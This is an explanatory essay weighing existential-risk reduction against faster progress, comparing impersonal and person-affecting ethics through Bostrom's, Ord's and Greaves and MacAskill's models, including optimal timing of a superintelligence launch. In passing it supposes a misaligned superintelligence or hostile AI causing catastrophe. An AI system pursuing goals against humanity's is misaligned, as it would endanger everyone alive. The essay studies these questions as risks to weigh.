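# Should reducing existential risk take priority over faster technological progress? Impersonal and person-affecting answers

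## The choice between safety and speed, and two ways of counting people

Some technologies bring large benefits along with dangers that more time would reduce. Drug regulators and aircraft engineers routinely weigh having such a technology early against having it safely. Philosophers and economists have studied an extreme version of this choice, in which the danger is the end of humanity. In *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) argued that the answer depends on whose lives count. If we count every person who could ever live, we should put safety far ahead of speed, but if we count only particular people, which in practice means those alive now, we have to balance the two.

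Suppose scientists have a technology that would end most disease, and anyone alive when it is introduced could expect a much longer and healthier life. Using it now would also carry a 10% chance of killing everyone. Further study would gradually lower that risk, to 2% after forty years. But by then roughly half of the people now alive will have died, most of them from diseases the technology would have cured. Should humanity use it now, or wait?

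The figures are illustrative, but each stands for something that the real arguments try to estimate. *Ordinary mortality* is the yearly chance that an individual dies of age, disease or accident. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts the worldwide toll at 170,000 deaths a day, or about 62 million a year. The *cost of delay* is the value lost because a benefit arrives later, and it can be measured in life-years that living people lose or in future lives that never happen. The *rate of safety progress* is the percentage of the remaining danger that a year of further safety work removes, which is about 4% in the example.

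Safety and speed conflict in this case because the technology itself creates the danger and waiting reduces it. If either condition is missing, the conflict mostly disappears. If forty years of study left the danger at 10%, waiting would lose lives and gain nothing. Many technologies are also protective, and the sooner a better vaccine or a way of deflecting asteroids arrives, the safer humanity is. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* gives a very old example from China's Warring States era, when the school of Mo Zi developed and spread knowledge of defensive warfare to make attacking other states impractical. Waiting can even be the more dangerous option if the world faces other threats in the meantime that the technology would remove.

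### Existential catastrophe and its two kinds of risk

An *existential catastrophe* is an event that ends humanity or permanently and drastically curtails its potential, and *existential risk* is the chance of one. Extinction is the simple case, and could result from a large enough asteroid or an engineered pandemic. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would be a permanent curtailment. People would go on living, perhaps for a very long time, but most of what humanity might have become would be lost. A war that killed a billion people would be among the worst events in history, but it would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors eventually rebuilt.

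The definition of existential catastrophe is less settled than this suggests. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveys several usable definitions, which differ, for instance, on whether what is lost is potential or expected value. The economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, use a narrower definition, under which a catastrophe must kill everyone or permanently set global welfare to about zero. A comfortable but permanently stunted civilisation would be an existential catastrophe on Bostrom's definition but not on theirs. The difference matters here because such a future might do very little harm to people alive today. On Bostrom's definition, never using a technology is also not automatically the safe choice, because a permanent ban on something humanity needed to flourish could itself curtail humanity's potential.

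Existential risks also differ in how they depend on time. *Background existential risk* is the yearly chance of existential catastrophe for as long as the world stays in its present vulnerable condition. It is also called *state risk*, because it comes from being in a certain state. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *State vs. step risk* gives the example of an asteroid. If nobody can deflect it, the chance of a collision by 2030 is higher than the chance of one by 2029, because there is an extra year in which it could happen. The risk of nuclear war accumulates in the same way. Because state risk accumulates, there is always some reason to leave the dangerous state sooner.

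*Transition risk*, or *step risk*, is the one-off chance of catastrophe from introducing a technology, such as the 10% in the example. It arises only when the step begins, and it does not generally grow with the length of the transition. There is therefore no general presumption for or against postponing the step, and the choice depends on whether delay makes this particular step safer. AI is perhaps the clearest case, according to the same entry.

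Background existential risk and ordinary mortality are very different losses, though they are easy to confuse because both accumulate each year the world waits. Ordinary mortality will kill nearly everyone now alive, but humanity will continue because other people will take their place. Background existential risk is the chance that humanity will end, with no one to replace those who die.

### Expected value

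Arguments about safety and speed nearly always compare options by their *expected value*, which is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. We can measure value here by the number of people, out of the 8 billion or so now alive, who live to receive the cure.

Use it now: 0.90 × 8 billion = 7.2 billion people

Wait forty years: 0.98 × 4 billion ≈ 3.9 billion people

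By this measure, using the technology now is much better than waiting. The measure is crude because it ignores the ordinary years people would enjoy during the wait, but a more careful one would have the same structure.

Now keep the facts the same but count the survival of humanity instead. Humanity has a 90% chance of surviving if it uses the technology now and a 98% chance if it waits, so waiting is better by this measure.

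Background existential risk can reverse the second result. If each year of waiting carries a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, humanity's chance of surviving both the forty years and the transition falls from 98% to about 94%, which is still higher than the 90% chance without waiting. At 0.3% a year, it falls to about 87%, and waiting becomes the worse choice even for someone who cares only about humanity's survival.

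The *acceptable risk* is the highest transition risk at which going ahead now beats waiting, according to a given model and set of values. If we again leave out background existential risk and compare going ahead only with the forty-year wait, someone who counts living people cured should accept any transition risk below 51%, while someone who counts only the survival of humanity should accept nothing above 2%. Much of the disagreement about speed has this form. Better estimates of the danger would not remove it, because two people could agree on every estimate and still accept very different levels of risk, and calculating expected value does not settle which outcomes to count.

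### Two ways of counting people

On an *impersonal view*, an outcome can be better because it contains more good lives, even if no particular person is better off. The standard example is *total utilitarianism*, the theory that we should maximize the total wellbeing of everyone who ever lives, whoever they are.

On a *person-affecting view*, outcomes matter because of how they affect particular people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* traces the idea to Derek Parfit and Jan Narveson. Parfit, who later challenged the idea, expressed it as "what is bad must be bad for someone". Narveson said that morality favours making people happy but is neutral about creating happy people.

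The two views can disagree sharply about extinction, as a simple example shows. Ana is the only person alive, and there are two possible futures. In the first, she lives for 75 good years and has a son, Carl, who lives for 80. In the second, she lives for 80 good years, has no child, and is the last person ever to live. A total utilitarian counts 155 good years in the first future and 80 in the second, and so strongly prefers the first. On the person-affecting view, the second is better because Ana lives five years longer and, although Carl would have enjoyed his life, nobody suffers from his absence if he never exists.

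Human extinction is the second possible future that would affect billions of people. To a total utilitarian, it means the loss of every life that would have followed, and those could vastly outnumber the lives cut short. On the person-affecting view, extinction is still terrible when it kills people, because they lose the rest of their lives, but the absence of later generations adds nothing to the loss.

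Sudden death is bad on both views, which makes them a little harder to compare. Parfit opens *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* with a case that doesn't involve it. People discover how to live for a thousand years, in a way that leaves them unable to have children. Everyone chooses the long life, and when they have all died, human history ends. Nobody dies early and everyone gets what they chose, so on a strict person-affecting view, there is no victim. A total utilitarian will call the outcome a disaster if the missing generations would have had more total wellbeing than the extra centuries provided.

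### The non-identity problem

What happens now will affect the billions of people who will live after us, but it also determines who those people will be. This makes it hard for a person-affecting view to give great weight to the future.

Each person grows from one particular egg and one particular sperm. If the same parents had conceived a month later, or probably even a second later, a different sperm would have reached the egg and they would have had a different child. Gregory Kavka called this the "precariousness" of existence. Any large policy affects where people work, whom they meet and when they go to bed, so it changes the timing of a huge number of conceptions. The effect spreads over generations, because different children grow up to have different children of their own. Parfit asked how many people could truly claim that they would have been born even if nobody had invented railways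 and motor cars.

The ethical consequence is the *non-identity problem*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts a case of Parfit's in which a community decides to use up its natural resources instead of conserving them. Life is slightly better for the next two centuries and much worse after that. If the community had chosen conservation, different couples would have met and had different children, so the particular people living in the third century after the decision would never have existed. If their lives are still worth living, the decision has not made them worse off than they would otherwise have been. A person-affecting view therefore struggles to explain what was wrong with the decision, even though it seems obvious that these people have a complaint.

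Many philosophers take this as a reason to give up the person-affecting idea and adopt an impersonal theory. Others repair the person-affecting idea, for example with "wide" versions that compare the different people who would live in different futures.

If one world uses the disease-ending technology now and another waits forty years, the two will soon contain entirely different children. Hardly anyone conceived after the decision takes effect would exist in both worlds, so hardly any of them can be better off in one than in the other. The *narrow* person-affecting view counts only people who exist now or will exist whatever we do. The group of future people who will exist whatever we do could in theory be enormous, but in practice it is almost empty. The one exception Bostrom mentions is pregnancies already under way. The narrow view therefore counts almost only people alive now, even though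 it gives no special importance to the present as such. The 2026 paper directly defines the person-affecting perspective as the one that focuses on the interests of existing people.

### Why the question is live, and four answers to it

Both sides now apply these ideas above all to advanced AI. *AGI*, artificial general intelligence, is AI at about human level across fields, and *superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, wants development stopped. In *The Problem*, it says that human extinction is the default outcome if governments do not intervene. In a 2026 paper, Bostrom asks when people alive today should want the *launch*, the moment at which superintelligence goes into full use, and finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. He admits that a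 launch at a single moment is a simplification, since the real process may be gradual. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls the paper's single-minded focus on the living very uncharacteristic of Bostrom, whose earlier work did so much to direct attention to the far future. Politics has also shifted. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the opportunity in AI, not its risk, has been driving many political decisions in 2025–2026.

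Both the impersonal and the person-affecting view can support either safety or speed, although the first two calculations paired the impersonal view with safety and the person-affecting view with speed. On the impersonal view, moving faster can be the better bet for humanity as a whole if the background existential risk is high enough. The person-affecting view can also favor safety, because people alive today could die in a catastrophe.

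| | Impersonal view: all possible future lives count | Person-affecting view (narrow): in practice, people alive now count |
|---|---|---|
| **Safety first** | A catastrophe would forfeit every later generation, while a delay would cost only a small part of a very long future. | A catastrophe would kill people alive now, who may also have very long lives to lose, so a delay that lowers the risk enough is worth its cost to them. |
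| **Speed first** | The world is already in danger, and faster progress could shorten the time it spends exposed to background existential risk. | People alive now are dying of age and disease, and only an early arrival would save most of them. |

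## The impersonal case for putting safety first

The impersonal case for safety starts with a calculation that seems to favour speed. If a good life has value whoever lives it, then each year humanity stays on one planet, we lose the value of the vastly larger number of people who could have lived well elsewhere. Bostrom opens *Astronomical Waste* by estimating how fast this loss is growing.

### How many lives a second of delay costs

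His estimate covers only the roughly 10¹³ (ten trillion) stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. Humanity might reach much further, but the larger the region, the more likely another civilisation would settle parts of it first.

The number of people each star could support depends on whether minds can run on computers. If they can, a planet-sized computer drawing on one star's energy might perform 10⁴² operations per second. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷ or fewer, so each star could support about 10²⁵ minds at a time. If a life lasts about a century, the figures are:

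Digital minds: 10¹³ stars × 10²⁵ minds = 10³⁸ lives per century, or roughly 10²⁹ per second

Biological people: 10¹³ stars × 10¹⁰ people = 10²³ lives per century, or over 10¹³ per second

The second line assumes ten billion people around an average star, slightly more than live on Earth now. Both figures depend on technology that nobody has built, and Bostrom says their exact size doesn't matter as long as they are huge.

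Even on the lower estimate, bringing the settlement of space forward by one second would allow more than ten trillion extra people to live. Making the economy very slightly more productive might achieve this, and hardly any charity could do as much good. A total utilitarian who considered only this calculation would conclude that almost nothing is as urgent as technological progress.

### Why the argument reverses

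The calculation so far leaves out the chance that humanity never settles space at all. Extinction would destroy the whole future, whereas any delay we could realistically cause would take away only a minute part of it, because the future is so long. Many writers who cite Bostrom use "astronomical waste" for the loss from extinction, but his title refers to the loss from delay. Some now call the loss from extinction "astronomical stakes" to distinguish the two.

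Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* treats the value of the future as the area under a curve that shows how well things are going at each moment. Suppose the curve is flat, which is the simplest case, so that an advanced civilisation would produce the same value, *v*, every year until a fixed date *T* years from now. Humanity's chance of surviving to build that civilisation is *p* if it goes ahead at once, and waiting *d* years raises that chance by *Δp*.

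Go ahead now: *p* × *v* × *T*

Wait: (*p* + *Δp*) × *v* × (*T* − *d*)

The two are equal when *d* = *T* × *Δp* / (*p* + *Δp*). If survival is already likely, the denominator is close to 1, so the break-even delay is approximately *T* multiplied by the change in survival probability. Bostrom notes that galaxies last for billions of years. If *T* is one billion years, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point justifies a delay of up to 0.01 × 1 billion = 10 million years, which he gives as a minimum. The break-even delay is longer if survival is less likely, because less is lost by postponing a future that may well not happen. Raising the chance from 50% to 51% justifies a delay of nearly 20 million years.

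The break-even delay does not depend on the value per year, *v*. Someone who thinks that digital minds are impossible, or that nobody will ever leave the solar system, should therefore reach the same break-even delay as Bostrom if they expect the future to be equally long. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill 2021) collects several benchmarks for how long humanity might last, and none of those below requires leaving Earth.

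| Benchmark for humanity's future | Years | Delay worth one percentage point of survival |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound from our record of surviving natural dangers | 87,000 | about 870 years |
| Lifespan of a typical mammal species | 1 million | about 10,000 years |
| Time for which Earth stays habitable | 1 billion | about 10 million years |

Political disputes about new technology concern delays of years or decades. Even on the figures in the first row, cutting existential risk by much less than one percentage point would justify delays of that length.

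### What the calculation assumes

The most obvious assumption is that the future will be long. If humanity could expect only another thousand years, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth about ten years of delay. The future could be short even if nothing in nature limits us. If civilisation survived the introduction of a dangerous technology but then faced a 1% chance of destruction every year, it would last about a century on average, and a percentage point would be worth only about one year. The philosopher David Thorstad has developed this point into a detailed objection.

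Discounting has the same effect as a yearly risk. If each year counts for 1% less than the one before, an endless future is worth only about a hundred undiscounted years, so cutting existential risk by one percentage point is again worth about one year of delay. The figure stays at 10 million years only if the discount rate is no more than about one billionth per year. When Bostrom argues that delay wastes an enormous number of lives, he says his conclusion can accommodate some discounting. The case for putting safety before speed can accommodate much less. Greaves and MacAskill concede that even a modest preference for earlier wellbeing would defeat their case for the far future. They reply that moral philosophers almost universally reject this preference, though economists are more divided. In one survey of specialists in discounting, 38% agreed that the rate should be zero.

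The calculation also assumes that value adds up across people and generations, and that the reduction in risk lasts. If a safety measure only moved a catastrophe from this year to next year, it would add one year of civilisation, not a billion. Greaves and MacAskill explain why some measures have longer-lasting effects. Extinction is a *persistent state*, meaning that a world that enters it stays there for an extremely long time, and the survival of humanity may be one too. An action that changes which of these states the world ends up in has effects that don't fade. The reduction in risk must also exceed any background existential risk that humanity runs while it waits.

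The formula favours speed in one respect, because it assumes that humanity will end on a fixed date, so every year of delay comes off the total. Ord's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* shows that the benefit of speed depends on this assumption. If the end date is fixed regardless of what humanity does, progressing a year sooner adds a year at the more advanced level. But if faster progress also brings the end a year closer, the extra year disappears. By the same reasoning, a delay that pushed back both the advanced civilisation and its end would lose almost nothing.

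### How much of the universe a delay would cost

The expansion of the universe sets something like a fixed deadline, which lets us estimate more carefully how much we lose by waiting. Distant galaxies are moving away from us faster and faster, and eventually even light from Earth will no longer reach them. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) calculates that about 20 billion galaxies are still within reach and that we lose about three of them every year.

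Three galaxies are only about one part in five billion of what we could reach, though they contain an enormous number of stars. Waiting a million years would put about 0.02% of the total out of reach, and waiting 50 million years would put 1% out of reach. The loss becomes large, at about 20%, only with delays of around a billion years. After 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of our Local Group would remain within reach.

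A year's delay is therefore worthwhile if it improves our chance of setting out by one part in five billion. A 1% improvement would justify a delay of about 50 million years, five times Bostrom's figure. In *The precipice* (2020), Ord writes that "it is this relative reduction in our potential that matters". Absolute numbers don't help the case for haste either, because a year's delay loses about three galaxies, while an extra one-in-five-billion chance of extinction means an expected loss of about four.

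Stars also burn while we wait, but this waste, which Bostrom emphasised in 2003, may matter surprisingly little. According to Ord, stars will give off less than 0.1% of their mass as light. Matter falling towards a black hole can release 5.7% of its mass as light, so a civilisation that learned to use this process, or something like it, would lose little from the wasted starlight. If it could use only starlight, waiting would waste more than the count of galaxies suggests.

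These figures depend on the standard model of cosmology, in which the density of dark energy, the unknown energy driving the universe's accelerating expansion, stays constant. The evidence Ord reviewed fitted that model but didn't rule out the alternatives. In one, the expansion eventually tears apart galaxies, planets and atoms, so a civilisation would have much less time and more reason to hurry. In another, the acceleration doesn't last and we could reach an unlimited number of galaxies, so a delay would put none of them permanently out of range.

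### From an argument to a rule

In 2003, Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk should be a utilitarian's "priority number one, two, three and four". He had proposed a similar priority in 2002 as a rule of thumb called *maxipok*, and in 2013 he restated it for anyone acting out of impartial concern for others. As quoted in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*, the rule is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. The rule is useful because this probability, though extremely hard to estimate, is slightly easier to estimate than the total value of the future.

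Maxipok works well only if most of the difference in value lies between catastrophe and everything else. In *Against Maxipok*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) argue that this assumption of "dichotomy" is false, because early choices about institutions, or about the values built into AI, could permanently make a surviving civilisation better or worse. The version on the website of Forethought, a research organisation, gives the example of a world government that could cut the risk of extinction from 1% to zero, but would lock in authoritarian rule and lower the value of the whole future by 5%. Maxipok implies choosing the world government, even though the status quo has the higher expected value (0.99 against 0.95).

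This is a good objection to maxipok, but it barely affects the comparison between safety and delay. By Ord's figures, waiting a decade loses about one part in 500 million of the reachable universe, far less than 5%. The danger is in how humanity enforces the wait. A permanent tyranny set up to control a technology could easily lose more of the future's value than the delay would, and someone who cares about the whole future has to count that loss too.

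Greaves and MacAskill defend *strong longtermism*, a broader claim than maxipok. They argue that in the most important decisions we face today, any option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. They define the far future as everything from about a century on. They test this claim by comparing ways of spending money. Insecticide-treated bednets save a life from malaria for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They then estimate what $100 would do if society spent it on reducing various risks, using three figures for the expected number of future people.

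| Use of $100 | 10²⁴ future people | 10¹⁸ future people | 10¹⁴ future people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bednets (lives saved in the near future) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Detecting large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preventing pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Making advanced AI safer | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

The last column excludes digital minds and space settlement and assumes ten billion people per century on Earth for a million years. On these assumptions, asteroid detection does far worse than bednets, and pandemic prevention does slightly worse. Work on AI still does 4,000 times better than bednets, but its figures are the least secure. They assume that the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is at least 0.1% and that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent 1% of such catastrophes. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that there is no hard quantitative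 evidence for the cost-effectiveness of this work.

The comparison also concerns additional spending at a time when very few people were working on these problems. Greaves and MacAskill aren't sure that strong longtermism would still hold if the world already spent a tenth of its income on the far future. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney say the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of the view, and they leave open whether a more expansive form is true. So the case for spending much more on safety is stronger than the case for Bostrom's four priorities, which leave no room for anything else.

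### Impersonal views that are not utilitarian

The break-even formula doesn't specify what makes a life good. Bostrom points out that we could replace pleasure or satisfied desires with a broader idea of welfare that includes meaningful relationships, noble character, individual expression and the appreciation of beauty. An astronomical number of lives rich in these things would still be astronomically valuable, provided that a person's welfare doesn't count for less because many other people are also happy or because it comes later.

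He also allows the first condition to hold only in part. If diversity is valuable in itself, the millionth flourishing society adds less than the first because it resembles others. Total value would then grow more slowly as the population rose, but it could still be enormous if some other large part of the good kept adding up. This kind of view may even strengthen the case for putting safety before speed. Someone who mainly wants humanity to understand the universe or produce its greatest art loses little if those achievements come a thousand years late, whereas extinction would prevent them.

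Risk aversion can also support putting safety first. Greaves and MacAskill argue that someone averse to risk should care more about preventing catastrophes than someone who maximises expected welfare, and that much the same is true of someone who gives extra weight to the worse off. They also consider a pessimist who expects future lives to be bad on balance. This person has no reason to prevent extinction, but does have a reason to prevent an existential catastrophe in which a huge population lives on under a permanent tyranny or a hostile AI.

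Many people believe that morality also includes rights and limits on what it can demand. Greaves and MacAskill argue that these people should still choose a nearly best option when the stakes are very high, the option violates no serious rights, and the personal sacrifice is comparatively small. This seems plausible for a choice between two charities, but it is harder to apply to delaying a life-saving technology, because the people who would die waiting are making a very large sacrifice and most of them never agreed to it.

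### Is this a wager on tiny probabilities?

Bostrom claims that if our actions have "even the slightest effect" on the probability that we eventually settle space, this outweighs any effect on when we do. Many people find this suspicious. It resembles Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of infinite happiness in heaven outweighs everything we might give up on Earth. Greaves and MacAskill give a secular example. You can save a thousand people for certain, or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble saves a thousand times as many people in expectation, but it will almost certainly save no one, and the thousand people you could have saved will die.

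The worry about betting on tiny probabilities is a particular problem here because it can favour speed. One project might reliably bring a flourishing civilisation forward by a year, while another has a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of preventing extinction. If the future lasts a billion years, the second project is worth ten years of progress in expectation, ten times as much as the first. Yet the second will almost certainly achieve nothing, while the first would add more than 10²⁰ lives even on Bostrom's biological estimate. Someone could accept everything Bostrom says about the value of future people and still choose speed because they refuse to bet on minuscule probabilities.

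Perhaps we should ignore probabilities below some threshold, an approach *Some thoughts on fanaticism* defends. But a series of sensible choices can add up to a reckless gamble. Suppose you are certain to receive one extra year of happy life, and I offer to multiply the prize by ten if you accept a chance of winning that is 1% lower. That sounds like a good trade. After 2,000 trades, the prize is unimaginably large, but your chance of getting it is about two in a billion.

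Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, prove that every theory has an implication that is hard to accept in cases like this. A theory can be *reckless* and give up any certain good for a tiny chance of something enormous, it can be *timid* and sometimes refuse an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk, or it can deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), responds that decision theory stops working when values are huge, and that we can then set it aside without being irrational. Greaves and MacAskill suspect that the drawbacks of avoiding recklessness are too great, but they regard this as one of the most plausible ways for their argument to fail and don't think anyone can confidently settle it yet.

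The choice between safety and speed doesn't always require deciding whether to act on tiny probabilities. People wear helmets to reduce a risk of death that is about one in a million for a 35-mile bicycle ride, and this isn't considered fanatical. Greaves and MacAskill's cautious estimate is that $1 billion spent on AI safety has at least a one-in-100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. Decisions about when to introduce a dangerous technology could involve far larger probabilities. In the example of the cure for most diseases, waiting forty years raises humanity's chance of surviving the transition from 90% to 98%. By the break-even formula, the wait is worthwhile if humanity can otherwise expect more than about 490 years of the benefits, so the case for waiting doesn't depend on settling other galaxies, creating digital minds or acting on tiny probabilities.

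The reply is weaker for individuals. If $1 billion reduces the risk of catastrophe by one in 100,000, a donor who gives $10,000 reduces it by about one in ten billion, and Greaves and MacAskill know of few everyday decisions that depend on such a small chance. The reply is weaker still for a long delay that would barely change the risk. The formula can justify such a delay, but only to someone willing to accept whatever expected value implies.

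## The case for speed on behalf of people alive today

On the impersonal view, a delay of a few decades matters very little, but many people alive now would die before a cure arrived. In the last part of his 2003 paper, Bostrom asked whether a person-affecting utilitarian should emphasise speed, safety or something else. His answer depends on how long people now alive might live.

### A 1% chance of a very long life

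Suppose that nobody alive today will live much longer than people do now. Sudden extinction would then take about 40 years of life from each person on average, or some 240 billion years in total for the six billion people alive in 2003. Bostrom considered this loss comparable to those from poverty, hunger and disease. Someone who cared only about existing people should see existential risk as very important, but not as the only thing that matters. They should decide where to put their effort by what they are well placed to do.

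Life extension changes this. Several well-known technologists expected machines to surpass human intelligence, or medicine to halt ageing, within a few decades. Bostrom argued that even readers who doubt these predictions should put the chance of such a breakthrough at about 1% or more, because technological forecasts are too unreliable to justify a lower figure.

If success meant a billion years of good life, even a 1% chance of it would be worth ten million years in expectation, compared with the 40 years people otherwise have left. This assumes that extra years and resources remain valuable. Bostrom admitted that Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically happier than people with far less money. But he thought advanced technology might turn resources into wellbeing in new ways, by prolonging life and expanding mental powers, and that it was unclear whether these benefits would diminish sharply.

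If they don't, extinction would deprive living people of vastly more than 40 years each. Someone who died of old age just before the breakthrough would lose just as much. Someone with a person-affecting view therefore has to weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe. Bostrom didn't weigh these risks in 2003, and his 2026 paper is largely an attempt to do so.

### Launching now or never

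The 2026 paper compares developing superintelligence to risky heart surgery, because a patient who declines the surgery still has heart disease. Critics of AI development often compare it instead to Russian roulette, which a person can safely decline to play. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom answers that everyone also dies if nobody builds it. According to Futurism's *Man Behind Simulation Hypothesis Warns That Extinction of Humanity Is a Risk*, the journalist Steven Levy objected that new people are normally born, and Bostrom replied that he was asking instead what would be best for the people who exist now.

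His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, which is roughly the difference between global life expectancy at birth (73) and the median age (a little over 30). With it, he supposes that medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate a person would live for another 1/0.0007 ≈ 1,400 years on average. If the launch kills everyone with probability *x*, it raises life expectancy when:

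(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, so *x* < 97%

Bostrom told an interviewer in November 2026 that a figure of 1,200 to 1,400 years may be "quite conservative", according to IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans*. The 97% limit depends heavily on assuming lives that long, whether or not they are plausible. If success added only 20 years, giving people 60 instead of 40, the limit would fall to 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life today, it would be 67%.

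A launch at a 97% risk would almost certainly kill everyone, and average life expectancy comes out ahead only because people would live so long in the remaining 3% of cases. In replies to readers of the online version, Bostrom says he means only that life expectancy would rise at any risk below 97%, not that such a risk is acceptable. He also says he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole of morality, though it may be one part of a more plausible view.

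The figure also refers to the chance that people die, not the chance that the AI has the wrong goals. A misaligned superintelligence might leave some or all people alive, so Bostrom thinks the tolerable chance of misalignment could be even higher.

### How long to wait

Hardly anyone who wants more safety work wants humanity to give up the technology forever, so a more useful model lets the launch date vary. Bostrom sets the yearly risk of death before launch, *m₀*, at 1/40 (2.5%) and the yearly risk afterwards, *m₁*, at 1/1,400 (0.07%). The transition risk falls at a continuous rate *r* as safety work proceeds. If a year's work removes 10% of that risk, *r* is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105.

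Waiting is worthwhile as long as the next bit of safety progress is worth more than the lives lost in the meantime. Suppose the transition risk has fallen to 18.6%, and consider one person deciding whether humanity should wait another year:

- Safety work at this rate removes about 1.96 percentage points of risk. Each point is worth 14 years of expected life (1% of 1,400), so the gain is about 27.5 years. The person also gets to live through the year of waiting, which brings the total to 28.5.
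- The person has a 2.5% chance of dying before the year is over. A launch now would be worth 81.4% of 1,400 years, or 1,139 years, so the expected loss is also about 28.5 years.

At 18.6%, then, waiting and launching are equally good. At any higher risk it's better to wait, and at any lower risk it's better to launch. In general:

Acceptable risk at launch = (*m₀* − *m₁*) / (*m₀* + *r*)

Best delay = (1/*r*) × ln(starting risk / acceptable risk)

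With 10% safety progress a year, a starting risk of 20% is just above the limit of about 19% and justifies a delay of about eight months. A starting risk of 50% justifies a delay of about nine years. The next table gives the limit and the resulting delays for other rates of progress.

| Danger removed by a year of safety work | Acceptable risk at launch | Delay if the risk starts at 20% | Delay if it starts at 50% | Delay if it starts at 80% |
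|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | none | none | none |
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Very slow and very fast progress both favour an early launch, though for opposite reasons. When progress is very slow, people die waiting for improvements that hardly come. When it's very fast, a short wait is enough. Long delays make sense only in between, and only if the danger is high to begin with. (One of Bostrom's own entries is wrong, as a reader pointed out. For a starting risk of 95% and 1% progress, he gives a delay of 14.3 years, but his formula gives 31.4.)

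The highest acceptable transition risk also depends heavily on which deaths the formula counts. Binder (2021) had already derived a similar rule in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, using background existential risk instead of ordinary mortality. If the background risk is 0.1% a year and safety work removes 10% of the transition risk a year, the highest acceptable transition risk is about 1%. Bostrom's limit is nearly twenty times higher because he counts ordinary deaths, which he assumes to be 2.5% of people a year.

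Missing the best date by a few years lowers life expectancy less than one might expect. The reader who found the error also asked what would happen if people were willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. With a starting risk of 20% and 10% progress, they would wait 11 years instead of eight months and could still expect to live about 1,000 years.

### Impatience, better lives and caution

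So far, every year of life has counted the same, regardless of when it comes, how good it is, or how many years the person already has. Bostrom relaxes these assumptions one at a time. Each row below keeps the changes from the rows above it, and every row assumes that safety work removes 10% of the danger a year.

| Version of the model | Delay from 20% risk | Delay from 50% risk | Delay from 80% risk |
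|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Future years discounted at 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life after launch twice as good | none | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Diminishing returns to extra life | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting makes people more cautious because most of the reward for a successful launch is far in the future. At 3% a year, a 1,400-year life is worth only about 33 undiscounted years, while the 40 years a person can expect without a launch are worth about 18. Discounting therefore reduces the value of success from 35 times that of ordinary life to less than twice. If the risk were 50% and safety work achieved nothing, the basic model would favour launching, but the discounted one would favour never launching.

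Better lives after launch, by contrast, justify accepting more risk, up to a limit. Once life after launch is good enough, only the chance of reaching it matters, and waiting may still improve that chance. With 10% progress and a 3% discount rate, the acceptable risk is 15% if life gets longer but no better, and 25% if it also becomes twice as good. It never exceeds 34%, however good life becomes.

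A better quality of life after launch can also reverse the effect of discounting, so that it shortens the best wait instead of lengthening it. Suppose life after launch would be ten times as good and the risk starts at 50%. Someone who doesn't discount should wait about nine years, but someone who discounts at 3% should wait only about four, because an impatient person minds waiting for something so much better.

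Some caution becomes reasonable again if longer life has diminishing returns. Few people would toss a coin to double their remaining years if tails meant dying at once, which suggests that they don't consider twice as many years twice as valuable. Bostrom uses a standard curve on which the value of a life grows with its length to the power 0.74, the middle of a range that health economists have estimated. On this curve, doubling a person's remaining life makes it only 1.67 times as valuable, so they would need about a 60% chance of winning to take the bet.

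The effect on the launch date is modest, because 1,400 years are still worth about 14 times as much as 40 under this curve. In the undiscounted choice between launching now and never launching, the curve would lower the limit only from 97% to about 93%. The estimates come from ordinary lifespans, so applying them to 1,400 years is an extrapolation, and it would take a much flatter curve to describe someone who sees little point in living past 200.

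### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Nobody can launch superintelligence today, so Bostrom's later models divide the wait before full deployment into two phases. Phase 1 lasts until AGI exists, and Phase 2 is any deliberate pause after that. In Phase 1, safety researchers have to work on weaker predecessors and guess which findings will carry over. In Phase 2, they can examine the actual system, test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. Bostrom therefore expects rapid progress when Phase 2 begins, followed by diminishing returns as researchers solve the easier problems.

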